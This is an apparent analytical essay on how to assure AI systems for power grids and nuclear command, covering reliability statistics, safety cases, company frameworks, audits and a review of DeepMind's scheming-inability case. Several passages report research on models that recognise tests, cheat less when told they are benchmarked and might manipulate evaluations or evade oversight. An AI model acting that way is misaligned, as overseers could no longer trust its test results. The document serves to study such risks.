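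The switching model might qualify for this exception. If it makes ten decisions a day, one failure in 100 years is one in 365,000 decisions, and the rule of three requires about 1.1 million simulated decisions without a failure. At ten seconds per decision, 100 copies of the model could finish in about 30 hours. Engineers would then have to grade all of those decisions, and the result would hold only if the simulated storms resembled real ones. For a failure limit of this size, making the simulation realistic and grading the decisions are probably harder than running enough trials.

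Some software has so few possible inputs that engineers can try them all. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) describes a test system at a British defence laboratory that could do this in a day, on 32 processor cores, for a program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three on-off flags, or about 134 million combinations. A timer or a simple interlock could be that small. A language model has too many possible inputs to try them all, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰ different ten-word messages.

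### What prior belief can contribute

Engineers usually know something about how a system works and how similar ones have behaved, and Bayesian statistics lets them combine that knowledge with test results. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini asked how much such knowledge could add to the evidence from testing.

An assessor who starts with no opinion about a system's reliability, and then sees it run for some period without failing, should give it about an even chance of running that long again without a failure. By the same reasoning, 300 years without a failure would give only a 75% chance of another 100. An assessor can conclude from 1,000 hours of testing that a system will typically run for a million hours only if they believed nearly as much before the test began.

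Conservative Bayesian inference tries to make such prior beliefs less arbitrary. The assessor states only what the evidence supports and assumes the worst about the rest. Suppose an assessor has good reason to be 90% sure that the switching model fails less than once in 1,000 years, and has no view about the remaining 10%. The worst possibility is that a bad model fails just over once in 100 years, since a test would take longest to expose it. After T clean years, the assessor's confidence that the model meets its limit is then at least

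0.9e^(−0.001T) / (0.9e^(−0.001T) + 0.1e^(−0.01T))

This reaches 95% after about 83 years instead of 300. If the assessor had started only 50% sure, it would take about 327 years.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies the method to autonomous vehicles, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that strong prior confidence could reduce the testing these vehicles need to a feasible amount. But most of the assurance would then come from that prior confidence, which someone would have to justify.

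According to Bertolino and Strigini's *Assessing the risk due to software faults* (1998), an assessor could reasonably be very confident that a program has no dangerous faults if it does something very simple, such as comparing a sensor reading with a threshold, and has been thoroughly checked. A formal proof that rules out a particular kind of failure could also justify such confidence about that kind of failure. This confidence can be worth more than a low failure rate. In the paper's example, a fleet of 400 airliners makes 3.6 million flights over 30 years. A program that fails on average once in 10 million flights has a 30% chance of failing at least once in that time, whereas 90% confidence that it has no dangerous faults leaves at most a 10% chance. It's hard to see what would justify that confidence in a large language model.

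The method can also mislead assessors. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that if tests may not be independent and the assessor starts with too little confidence, even favourable results eventually lower that confidence. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied records that count failures without distinguishing between types. A car's safety monitor can brake needlessly or miss a hazard, and counting these failures together can produce dangerously optimistic claims even when the assessor tries to be cautious. A grid operator should likewise record whether the model opened the wrong breaker or failed to open the right one.

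### Why copies can fail together

As with backup generators and warhead subsystems, multiplying the failure rates of separate programs is valid only if they fail independently. Butler and Finelli considered three programs that vote once a second, each with a one-in-a-million chance of error per vote. If the programs fail independently, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. Without that assumption, its chance of failing in a given hour could be between zero and about 1%.

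The computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently in an experiment published in 1986. They had 27 programmers separately write a program from the same specification, then ran all 27 versions on a million inputs. On average, a version failed on seven inputs in 10,000. If the failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on at most about 170 inputs. Two or more actually failed together on 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight versions failed at once.

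A likely reason is that some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose one input in 1,000 is hard, and each of two programs gets a random half of the hard ones wrong and everything else right. Each program then fails once in 2,000 inputs. If their failures were independent, both would fail on the same input once in 4 million, but they actually do so once in 4,000, because both get a quarter of the hard inputs wrong.

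Testing can reveal this problem when joint failures are common, as they were for Knight and Leveson, but it can't rule the problem out when they are rare. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, each program fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million hours, which is 1,000 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. A century of testing would most likely show no joint failure.

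Copies of one AI model are less independent than Knight and Leveson's programs because they share the same weights and training, so a second copy is a poor check on the first. Random variation between their answers may expose some mistakes, but it won't correct anything that both copies learned wrongly. Models from different vendors should be more independent, though they learn from much of the same public text. A conventional calculation of power flows would be more independent still, unless it uses the same false sensor reading as the AI model.

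The regulator needs to know how often the checker catches the mistakes that the first model actually makes, and a vendor that reports only the checker's overall accuracy leaves this out. In the example with hard inputs, the second program is right 1,999 times in 2,000 but misses half of the first program's errors.

### What AI adds to the problem

The rule of three applies only if future inputs resemble the tested ones. Language models can react to differences that a person would ignore. *Bounding the Black Box* cites research in which small changes to a request's format made leading models switch between refusing harmful requests and complying with them 5% to 20% of the time. A new alarm format from an equipment supplier could therefore matter to the grid operator even if every alarm means what it did before.

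Random testing assumes that test inputs resemble the inputs a model will receive in use, and an attacker breaks that assumption by choosing inputs deliberately. Suppose one message in a billion would make the model open the wrong breaker. Random tests would almost certainly miss it and the measured failure rate would be very low, but an attacker who found the message could send it every day.

Updates also limit how much testing can prove. If the vendor changes the model every six months, 100 substations collect only 50 system-years on each version, enough to support a claim of at most one failure in about 17 years. Experience with the old version may justify some confidence in the new one, but *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* concludes that each version of a vehicle's software still needs some road testing.

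### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. There is strong evidence that models can recognise tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and newer models from each of the large commercial developers did better than older ones. The benchmark doesn't measure whether models change their behaviour when they recognise a test.

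Researchers usually look for test awareness in a model's written reasoning, but a model can recognise a test without writing that down. The UK AI Security Institute found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but mentioned being tested without prompting 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0%. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), who cite these figures in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained a model to add a "§" to its answer when it recognised a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They then tried three families of tools that read a model's internal activity, but none could reliably predict which answers would contain the sign.

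*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) concludes that the evidence on whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour is mixed. One study it draws on found that mentioning a test has little effect on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. Another found that mentioning a test makes the model Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests.

Tests can also make models look less safe than they are in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in comparable real use at OpenAI, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's objective shifted its results substantially, in one direction when the stated objective was correct and in the opposite direction when it was incorrect.

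A small experiment with a newer model points the other way. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude models a task designed to elicit cheating. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark. With the same line, Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The blogger calls these results very tentative.

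Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, linked test awareness to a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that the company gives little or no estimate of the effect's size or whether it made the model look better or worse. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model under evaluation appeared to recognise the test.

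A larger sample doesn't correct for any of this. If the switching model behaves differently in a simulator, a million clean runs there only put an upper bound on its failure rate in simulators. Shadow running, in which the model receives live data but its commands aren't carried out, should be harder for it to distinguish from real operation, although it might detect that the grid never responds.

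### Proof, replay and certificates

Formal proof would avoid sampling, but it works only for small networks. *Bounding the Black Box* puts the practical limit at a few thousand neurons. In one comparison, an exact method took hours on collision-avoidance networks of 300 neurons and timed out after 24 hours on slightly larger ones. Even with unlimited computing power, someone would have to define "reckless advice during a storm" precisely enough to prove its absence.

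Realistic simulation is more practical. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, from June 2026, describes replaying real conversations, with personal details removed, and having a new model write the replies. This makes the test cases more representative and gives the model fewer signs that it is in a test. In a version using public data, OpenAI had five models write new replies to roughly 100,000 conversations and graded the replies for 19 kinds of bad behaviour.

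If a model got through all 100,000 replayed conversations without a serious failure, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its failure rate at three in 100,000, with 95% confidence. Such a test is useful for finding common problems before release, but it can't show that the failure rate is as low as one in a million. A utility that has never connected a model to its grid also has no conversations to replay. And because a switching command changes what the grid does next, the utility would need a simulator to model the grid's response.

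*Bounding the Black Box* proposes a more ambitious approach, in which a regulator first sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs that a certificate will cover. The developer then takes an input, makes many small random changes to it, and records the model's confidence in its most likely wrong answer each time. If those scores follow a normal distribution, the developer can calculate how often the model would choose a wrong answer, including cases too rare to appear in the sample. The developer repeats this for many inputs and averages the results.

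Extrapolating a failure rate from a sample is reliable only if the assumed distribution holds far beyond the data. Suppose a model's confidence in the wrong answer averages 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the model errs when that confidence passes 0.5. Under a normal distribution, this threshold is six standard deviations above the mean and would be passed about once in a billion times. But if one input change in 100,000 triggers very different behaviour, a sample of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of missing it, and the data would then still look normally distributed.

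When researchers tested language models with random typing errors, the scores often failed the test for normality, so the formal guarantee did not apply in those cases. The estimates were still close in an exhaustive check. For example, one estimate was 94.44% robust, and the true figure was 94.61%. But those failure rates are above 5%, and accuracy at that level is weak evidence of accuracy at one in a million.

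For very rare failures, averaging over many inputs again requires an impractical number of tests. The certificate uses Hoeffding's inequality to limit the sampling error, and the proposal's example is a car's braking camera with a limit of one failure in a billion. To get the error below one in a billion with 99% confidence, the inequality requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, which would take 73,000 years to test at a million images a second. At the same confidence, the rule of three would require 4.6 billion images. An error of one percentage point requires only about 23,000 images, so the method seems better suited to less strict failure limits.

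The certificate also excludes deliberate attacks and unfamiliar inputs, and a materially updated model needs a new one.

### Limiting what a failure can do

None of these methods can currently show that a language model fails as rarely as the most dangerous connections would require. This is consistent with EASA's refusal to accept learned components at its highest levels. The alternative, which warhead designers chose, is to base most of the safety argument on parts simple enough to test.

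In the grid example, one serious failure in ten becomes a blackout when safeguards are weak, so the vendor needs 300 clean system-years. The operator could add an interlock that blocks dangerous commands and that the model can't alter. If the interlock lets through fewer than one in 1,000, the model may fail once a year, and three clean system-years are enough to show that it fails no more often than that. Engineers can test the interlock with 3,000 dangerous commands in an afternoon. Each result has 95% confidence, so we can be at least 90% confident that both hold.

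The 3,000 commands have to resemble those the model would send when it goes wrong, including under attack. A model that keeps trying alternatives after each refusal may find the one harmful command that the interlock allows. Commands that are harmless separately could together black out a region, so the interlock may also need to check the state of the grid, which makes it more complicated and harder to test. The interlock will probably also block some useful switching, which reduces the model's benefit.

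A human reviewer is much harder to test this way. To show that control-room staff miss fewer than one bad recommendation in 1,000, the operator would have to slip 3,000 bad recommendations into exercises, and staff would have to reject every one. Staff would soon learn to expect them, and people who know they are in an exercise may be more careful than on an ordinary night shift.

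## What must an AI safety case show, and does its rigour rise with the stakes?

A utility that wants a language model in its control room can collect several kinds of evidence, such as shadow running, staff exercises and relay tests. None is enough alone, and a safety case explains how they fit together. Many safety cases use a scheme called claims, arguments and evidence, which Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) set out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is something people can inspect, such as a test result. An argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

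### A safety case for the control-room adviser

The top claim should name the system, the setting and the limit. For the grid operator's adviser, it could be that version 4 of the model, advising staff in the main control room and unable to send commands itself, will cause less than one major blackout in 1,000 years. That limit comes from the break-even calculation, since the adviser is worth $10 million a year and a major blackout costs $10 billion. Four smaller claims could support it:

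| Claim | Evidence | Doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The model makes at most one serious error a year | Three system-years of shadow running without one | The trial included no severe ice storm |
| Staff reject at least 99 in 100 of these errors | 300 bad recommendations in exercises, all rejected | Staff knew they were in an exercise |
| Relays stop at least nine in ten of the harmful actions that staff still take | 30 such actions in tests, all stopped | One false sensor reading misleads both the staff and the relays |
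| The setting stays as described | A locked software version and records of the model's access | The vendor updates the model, or someone lets it send commands |

The top claim follows from multiplying the figures in the first three claims. One error a year, times one in 100, times one in ten, gives one blackout in 1,000 years. Because the relays provide some of the protection, the operator needs only 300 bad recommendations for its exercises instead of 3,000.

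Safety engineers call the doubts in the last column "defeaters". If the one about the sensor is correct, the multiplication is invalid. For example, if half the errors that staff miss come from a false reading that also disables the relays, the expected rate would be one blackout in about 180 years, even though every test result in the table is correct. Engineers could look for this problem by testing the relays on the errors that staff found hardest to spot.

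Although each of the first three claims has 95% confidence, the operator's confidence that all three hold could be as low as 85%. Raising that minimum to 95% would require evidence from about 410 bad recommendations, 40 harmful actions and just over four system-years.

The fourth claim is easy to overlook. Lee and colleagues point out that a vendor may update a model outside the system owner's control, so the owner can't assume it is running the version it assessed. The utility would need a contract that forbids unannounced updates, and some way to check for them.

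If the operator wrote the same kind of case for the switching job, the second row would disappear, because no staff member approves the commands. The model would then be allowed to fail only once in 100 years, and the shadow running required would rise from three system-years to 300. For the log job, the operator might only have to show that engineers still check the original records before they schedule an outage. A safety case therefore becomes more demanding as the connection gets closer, provided that its top claim names a setting and a limit. Many AI safety cases have left out the setting, the limit or both.

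### Arguing about the model or about the whole system

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) helped extend safety cases to the most advanced general-purpose models. It divides a case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. It also puts the burden of proof on the developer, because the reader should assume the system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise.

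One illustrative safety case concerns a model that anyone with a free account can use. Under its threshold, the risk is unacceptable if the yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 or more people is one in 10 million or higher. British nuclear inspectors aim for the same frequency for accidents that kill 100 or more. By the rule of three, a developer would need 30 million system-years without such an event to support the figure by experience alone. The case relies instead on an "inability argument", that the model can't do certain dangerous things and so can't cause the harm. The argument allows for a year of expected improvements in how people use the model, after which the developer has to write a new case.

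An inability argument, which claims that a system lacks the ability to cause serious harm, makes some sense for a chatbot that strangers might misuse to make a weapon. It helps much less with an AI that advises grid operators, because recommending that they open the wrong breaker takes no unusual ability.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) starts from the whole system. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The argument about a general-purpose model is only one part of the case and supports an argument about the system that contains the model. Above that is an ethical argument about who benefits and who bears the risk. For a power grid, the ethical argument would have to address customers who could lose power and had no say in the decision.

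They expect more detailed arguments and evidence when a system is more critical, novel or uncertain. They also recognise that a better design can reduce how much has to be proved about the model. In their example, a monitor limits the commands an AI component can send to a drone's propellers, which may ease the demands on the component. The interlock at a substation limits commands in the same way.

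Another of their examples shows how to turn a hazard into a requirement. A satellite system that looks for wildfires must detect 95% of the active fires its instrument captures in the area, and emergency services must hear about a fire within three hours of its start. The system must also raise no more false alarms than the existing service, which averages 52 a month. Without the limit on false alarms, it could pass by reporting fires everywhere. An AI adviser for a power grid similarly needs limits on both bad recommendations and missed warnings, because with only the first it could pass by recommending nothing.

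Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that most AI safety cases start too late. Developers typically finish a model, test it and argue that it is safe to release because the tests found nothing too alarming. In aerospace, by contrast, an engine is safe to use because its designers made careful decisions throughout its development, and tests such as firing birds into it are only one part of that process. The paper calls for a safety case that begins before training and continues until the developer retires the system.

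This would make the grid operator more dependent on the vendor. The operator can describe its relays and night shifts, but only the vendor knows how it trained the AI. If the vendor won't disclose that, the early part of the safety case stays empty, and the decision should go against an operator that has the burden of proof.

The whole-system approach seems to best fit a rule based on connections, because it makes the setting part of the claim. The worked example in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* covers development, release and later use, but its top goal, that a frontier AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact", is very broad.

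### The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its top claim was that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", meaning even if it pursued goals its developers had not intended. DeepMind argued that a misaligned model could cause such harm only if it was as good as the most skilled people at acting unnoticed and had a basic awareness of its own situation. DeepMind tested for both abilities and concluded that the model fell short.

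*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) reports a review of this argument. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the top claim beforehand and could comment on a draft.

Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and wrote down any doubts, so that nobody would just adopt a colleague's view. The team then checked the scope and the logic, wrote its own description of the system, and worked out how the system might cause harm. It also assessed the test results and the cited literature. Finally, it wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that the safety case does not justify deployment.

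The most basic gap in DeepMind's safety case was that it didn't clearly describe the system. The paper doesn't specify whether "AI model" means the language model alone or also the memory, tools and safeguards around it. The case applies to "internal deployment", which could mean within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Google Cloud. The reviewers' description of the system has 11 components, including the person who assigns tasks, the person who reviews the work, the access controls and the logs. DeepMind tested only one of the 11, the language model. This is like testing the grid operator's model without specifying whether it will summarise logs or open breakers.

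DeepMind also published no analysis of whether the rigour of its case matched the danger. Safety engineers normally judge how critical a system is by how severe the harm could be, how many people or systems are exposed to it, and how easily someone could control it. The reviewers had to make this judgement themselves. They rated severity as high, because the case is about severe harm, and exposure as substantial, even if only DeepMind's staff used the model. They considered control uncertain because the misbehaviour in question would be hard to notice.

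The reviewers write that a comparable system in cars or aircraft would face the strictest requirements, including formal hazard analysis, numerical risk targets and independent assessment. The published safety case did not meet them. It also didn't define "severe harm", so the reviewers chose their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

The reviewers found "moderate" support for the claim that Gemini did poorly on the test tasks, but only "weak" support for the claim DeepMind needed, that Gemini lacked the abilities in real use. They also questioned the premise that a model would need exceptional skill to get past ordinary oversight. DeepMind supported this premise mainly with a short comparison to human employees, but the CrowdStrike and Knight Capital failures did enormous damage through faulty software updates that nobody was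 trying to hide.

The case was supposed to cover the model's immediate successors for about four months, but it included no measurable change that would end its validity. Meanwhile, the company would be working to improve its models' planning and awareness of context, because customers want these abilities.

Some of this criticism may be too harsh. The reviewers applied the standard for a deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the paper to make such a decision or had meant it as research. The missing documents may exist inside the company, so the review is better evidence of what the public case leaves out than of what DeepMind knows. One of the reviewers, Robin Bloomfield, helped develop Assurance 2.0, the method they used. The reviewers also praised the paper's clear structure and said its gaps reflect the state of the whole field.

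On first reading, some of the reviewers could already see much of what the review found. They say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material. A regulator could do the same by refusing to start a full review until the applicant supplies a system description and an analysis of how critical the system is. Checking that both exist would probably take days instead of months.

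### What triggers more evidence at AI companies

Company safety frameworks mostly call for more evidence as a model becomes more capable. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, from September 2025, sets "critical capability levels" for misuse, AI research and misalignment. According to Barrett and colleagues, DeepMind releases a model outside the company only after judging the assessment results acceptable. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework likewise ties safeguards to "High" and "Critical" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

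Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) takes somewhat more account of where a system is deployed. Version 3.4, in effect since July 8, lists four "capability or usage" thresholds. Three concern abilities, such as helping people make biological weapons. The fourth covers "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings". It applies when people rely heavily on a system that has extensive access to sensitive assets and some capacity to act on its own and deceive. Anthropic expects this threshold to matter first inside AI companies and perhaps later in government and elsewhere.

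The evidence for this fourth threshold is supposed to grow with the risk. At first, a developer's case may be fairly simple and rely on what its models can't do. As the danger becomes harder to rule out, the developer will probably also need monitoring, access restrictions, and evidence that its models don't tend to deceive or sabotage their users.

The grid adviser would probably still fall outside the threshold, which covers sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. A regional blackout would rarely do that. So a utility can't assume that a model is ready for its control room just because the vendor has complied with its own framework.

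These demands are also recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone. Its firm commitments are mostly about disclosure. It publishes a risk report every three to six months, and its chief executive and "responsible scaling officer" decide whether the assessment is adequate. If the argument depends heavily on competitors' models being just as risky, the board and an oversight trust must also approve it.

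The policy requires outside review when the public report omits important information and the model either can automate AI research or has dramatically accelerated it. The trust can also request a review. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research group, values the new reports but says they "still largely rely on self-reporting". Anthropic carries only half of the burden of proof, because it supplies the evidence but also judges it, and no outsider can rule against it under the policy.

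It can also be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Anthropic (2026) decided in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, but said that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and involved more subjective judgement than it would like. An inspector can much more easily check whether a model can open a circuit breaker.

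Test results may also become less reliable as models improve. Anthropic warns that AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. If AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, it says, developers should meet very high standards of evidence and consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence. A control room could face a milder version of this problem. If staff catch bad advice mainly by reading the model's explanations, a new version that writes more persuasive ones could weaken the second claim in the operator's safety case, even if its advice is better on average. The operator would therefore have to repeat the exercises after each update.

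### Graded audits

An auditor with access to confidential material could check some of what companies now report about themselves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of audit. Its cost estimates are loose, and its dates for the top two levels assume early investment.

| Level | Duration | What auditors can examine | Estimated cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
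| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | The model through its ordinary interface, and some internal information | $300,000 to $600,000 | Now |
| 2, moderate | Months or more | Some of the model's internals, safety cases, decision records and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years | All models, and any system or decision in the company | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
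| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records and hardware, with unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

These "AI Assurance Levels" describe how much an auditor has checked and how far a reader can trust the conclusion. At level 1 the auditor largely takes the company's word, while a level 4 audit should expose deliberate deception. Aviation's similarly named levels instead grade a component by how bad its failure would be.

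Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, so the level again depends mainly on capability. But they also say that higher levels suit risks that people worry about more, and they want particularly strong audit requirements when governments buy AI for fields such as health and defence. They leave open which AI needs which level. A regulator could extend the idea of matching levels to risk by asking for level 1 before a model summarises grid logs and level 3 before it switches equipment.

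For the adviser, a level 2 audit would be useful and affordable. The auditor would verify most or all of the vendor's safety case and confirm that the model it examined is the one in use, which would remove some of the doubt about updates. At $1 million, the audit would cost a tenth of the adviser's yearly benefit, and the vendor could spread the cost across its customers.

An adequate audit for the most dangerous connections may not exist yet. According to the proposal, a very sceptical party would not rely on even a level 3 audit when the stakes are very high. An audit of the AI company also can't show whether a utility's relays work or its night-shift staff are alert, so the utility needs its own evidence of both.

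### Safety cases written to confirm safety

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case. The Nimrod Review, which the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave published in 2009, found that the people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. They treated the case as paperwork and missed a serious fire hazard, a hot air duct close to places where leaking fuel could collect.

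Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that people who have to show a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and tend to overlook evidence that it isn't. She recommended trying to show that the system is unsafe instead. AI developers may be especially prone to this bias because they write their own safety cases under pressure to release a product.

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) defend safety cases against the criticism about confirmation bias. They say that defeaters answered it long ago, because they make authors write down what could prove them wrong. The DeepMind review suggests that writing down defeaters is only part of an answer. DeepMind had already identified many of the defeaters on the reviewers' list, such as the possibility that an AI acts too fast for human oversight, but had left them unresolved without estimating the remaining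 risk or explaining why it was acceptable.

Someone outside the project therefore has to be able to reject the case. The DeepMind reviewers followed Leveson's advice and set out to show that the model was not safe to deploy, but they had no power to stop its deployment. A grid regulator would have that power and could pay a separate team to write the case against deployment.

Haddon-Cave proposed replacing safety cases with "risk cases" to focus attention on what might go wrong. Some AI researchers now suggest writing a risk case alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. They argue that a good safety case already records hazards throughout a system's life, and that one which merely confirms a decision amounts to "paper safety". They may be right that a new name is unnecessary, but having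 a second team argue that the system is unsafe still seems worthwhile when the stakes are high.

There is little direct evidence on whether safety cases prevent accidents. Buhl and colleagues report that most practitioners consider them effective, while Habli and colleagues acknowledge that industries adopted them because they seemed sensible. Serious accidents are rare and industries differ in many other ways, so a fair comparison would be difficult. A regulator should probably treat a safety case as a good way to find gaps in the evidence, and shouldn't accept a weaker test result just because it is part of a well-organised argument.

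### Khlaaf and West on borrowed terms

Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, accuse AI companies of "safety revisionism", which means giving weaker meanings to established terms from safety engineering. They are mainly concerned about military AI, where officials could approve a system because it is described in familiar terms, even though it has not met the usual standards.

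A safety case is one of their examples. Traditionally, society or a regulator first decides how much risk is tolerable, and the developer then shows that a particular system, in a particular use, stays below that limit. Google DeepMind's framework, they write, used the safety case to help set the limit. A company that does this chooses how much risk is acceptable and then declares that its own system meets that standard.

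Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis during the Cold War, thought that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate the risks and society should decide which ones to accept. On this view, a company that supplies an AI model to a grid operator may calculate how often the model will cause a blackout, but it should not decide how many blackouts are tolerable.

They also object that general tests can't support claims about a specific job. Aviation authorities approve a particular design under particular requirements, and nobody certifies a "generic" vehicle for every use. Engineers in other industries can specify how reliable a safety function must be by giving it a "safety integrity level". A level 3 function fails between once in 1,000 and once in 10,000 demands, so the interlock that must let through fewer than one dangerous command in 1,000 would have to reach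 level 3. Engineers have no comparable target to check when a developer promises that a model won't cause "large-scale catastrophe".

Some of these criticisms apply less to the AI safety case literature as a whole. The sample case from Buhl and colleagues has a numerical limit and a defined scope. Anthropic says that outside bodies should ideally decide which developers' arguments are adequate. Capability tests are also useful for legitimate reasons, because a model that could help a stranger make a biological weapon is dangerous even if nobody connects it to other systems.

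A harder problem is that the required number may be meaningless. No one can currently show that a large language model causes a disaster less than once in 10 million years, and a developer under pressure to supply that figure may invent the assumptions behind it. For a system such as nuclear command, Khlaaf and West could fairly answer that a developer who can't support the required figure should not get approval. For the grid adviser, the operator can set a limit it can test and rely on the relays for the rest of the protection.

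They are less convincing when they reject human performance as a benchmark. They argue that AI fails differently and less predictably than people, and that some companies have used flattering comparisons with human drivers to excuse unreliable cars. Those are good reasons to analyse the AI's failures separately. But a regulator who ignored the blackouts that human operators already cause could reject a system that would reduce the total number of blackouts.

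## What evidence could justify AI in nuclear command?

No independent regulator licenses the equipment that a government uses to control its nuclear weapons. The armed forces that want an AI system also judge, mostly in secret, whether it is safe enough, and they can't test it in a real nuclear crisis before deploying it. Whoever carries the burden of proof inside the government may therefore also decide whether the evidence is sufficient.

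### Five jobs for AI

Nuclear command covers much more than the order to launch. It includes the satellites and radars that watch for an attack, the plans for responding, the communications links and the people who run them all. AI could do very different jobs in this system:

| Job | What AI might do | What is publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | Predict when a missile part will fail | The US Air Force uses AI for maintenance, though not necessarily of nuclear forces |
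| Communications security | Detect intruders and check that a message is genuine | The US is adding AI to the cybersecurity of its command system |
| Early warning | Combine satellite and radar data and discard false missile tracks | The US uses simple, rule-based AI; companies are developing machine-learning tools |
| Option planning | Suggest targets and responses | No confirmed nuclear use; the US military uses AI to plan conventional operations |
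| Launch authorisation | Decide to launch | No known use |

Experts disagree about how far AI has entered nuclear command. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), a report on a workshop of 30 officials and specialists, says AI is already part of early warning and signals processing. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, saw no evidence that any nuclear state even intended to put AI directly into its command system. The disagreement may be mostly about definitions, since the workshop counted programs that follow hand-written rules as AI.

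In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command called AI "integral" to the command's mission, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). But Scharre and Depp say in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) that nuclear uses of AI are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to intelligence analysis, conventional planning and office work. Both could be right, because analysts can use AI every day to sort data even if the equipment that carries launch orders contains none.

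AI can also affect a nuclear decision from outside the command system. Shanahan gives the example of a language model that an intelligence agency uses for ordinary analysis. Its output may end up in an assessment of an enemy's intentions, and the leader who reads the assessment may not know that AI contributed to it. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Without that disclosure, nobody can tell how closely the model is connected to the decision.

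### What governments have promised

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. In November 2024, Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that he wouldn't call this an agreement. The two governments put the same sentence in their accounts of the meeting. He still considers that a success by the standards of US-China arms control.

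The 2024 sentence covers less than the American policy because it omits the work of informing the decision. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, describes a system that the sentence could allow. AI processes the sensor data, assesses the threat and sends the national leader a confident recommendation with no other person involved, so the leader still makes the decision but knows only what the AI has reported.

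America's defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 includes a policy statement that AI should not compromise the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions (quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*).

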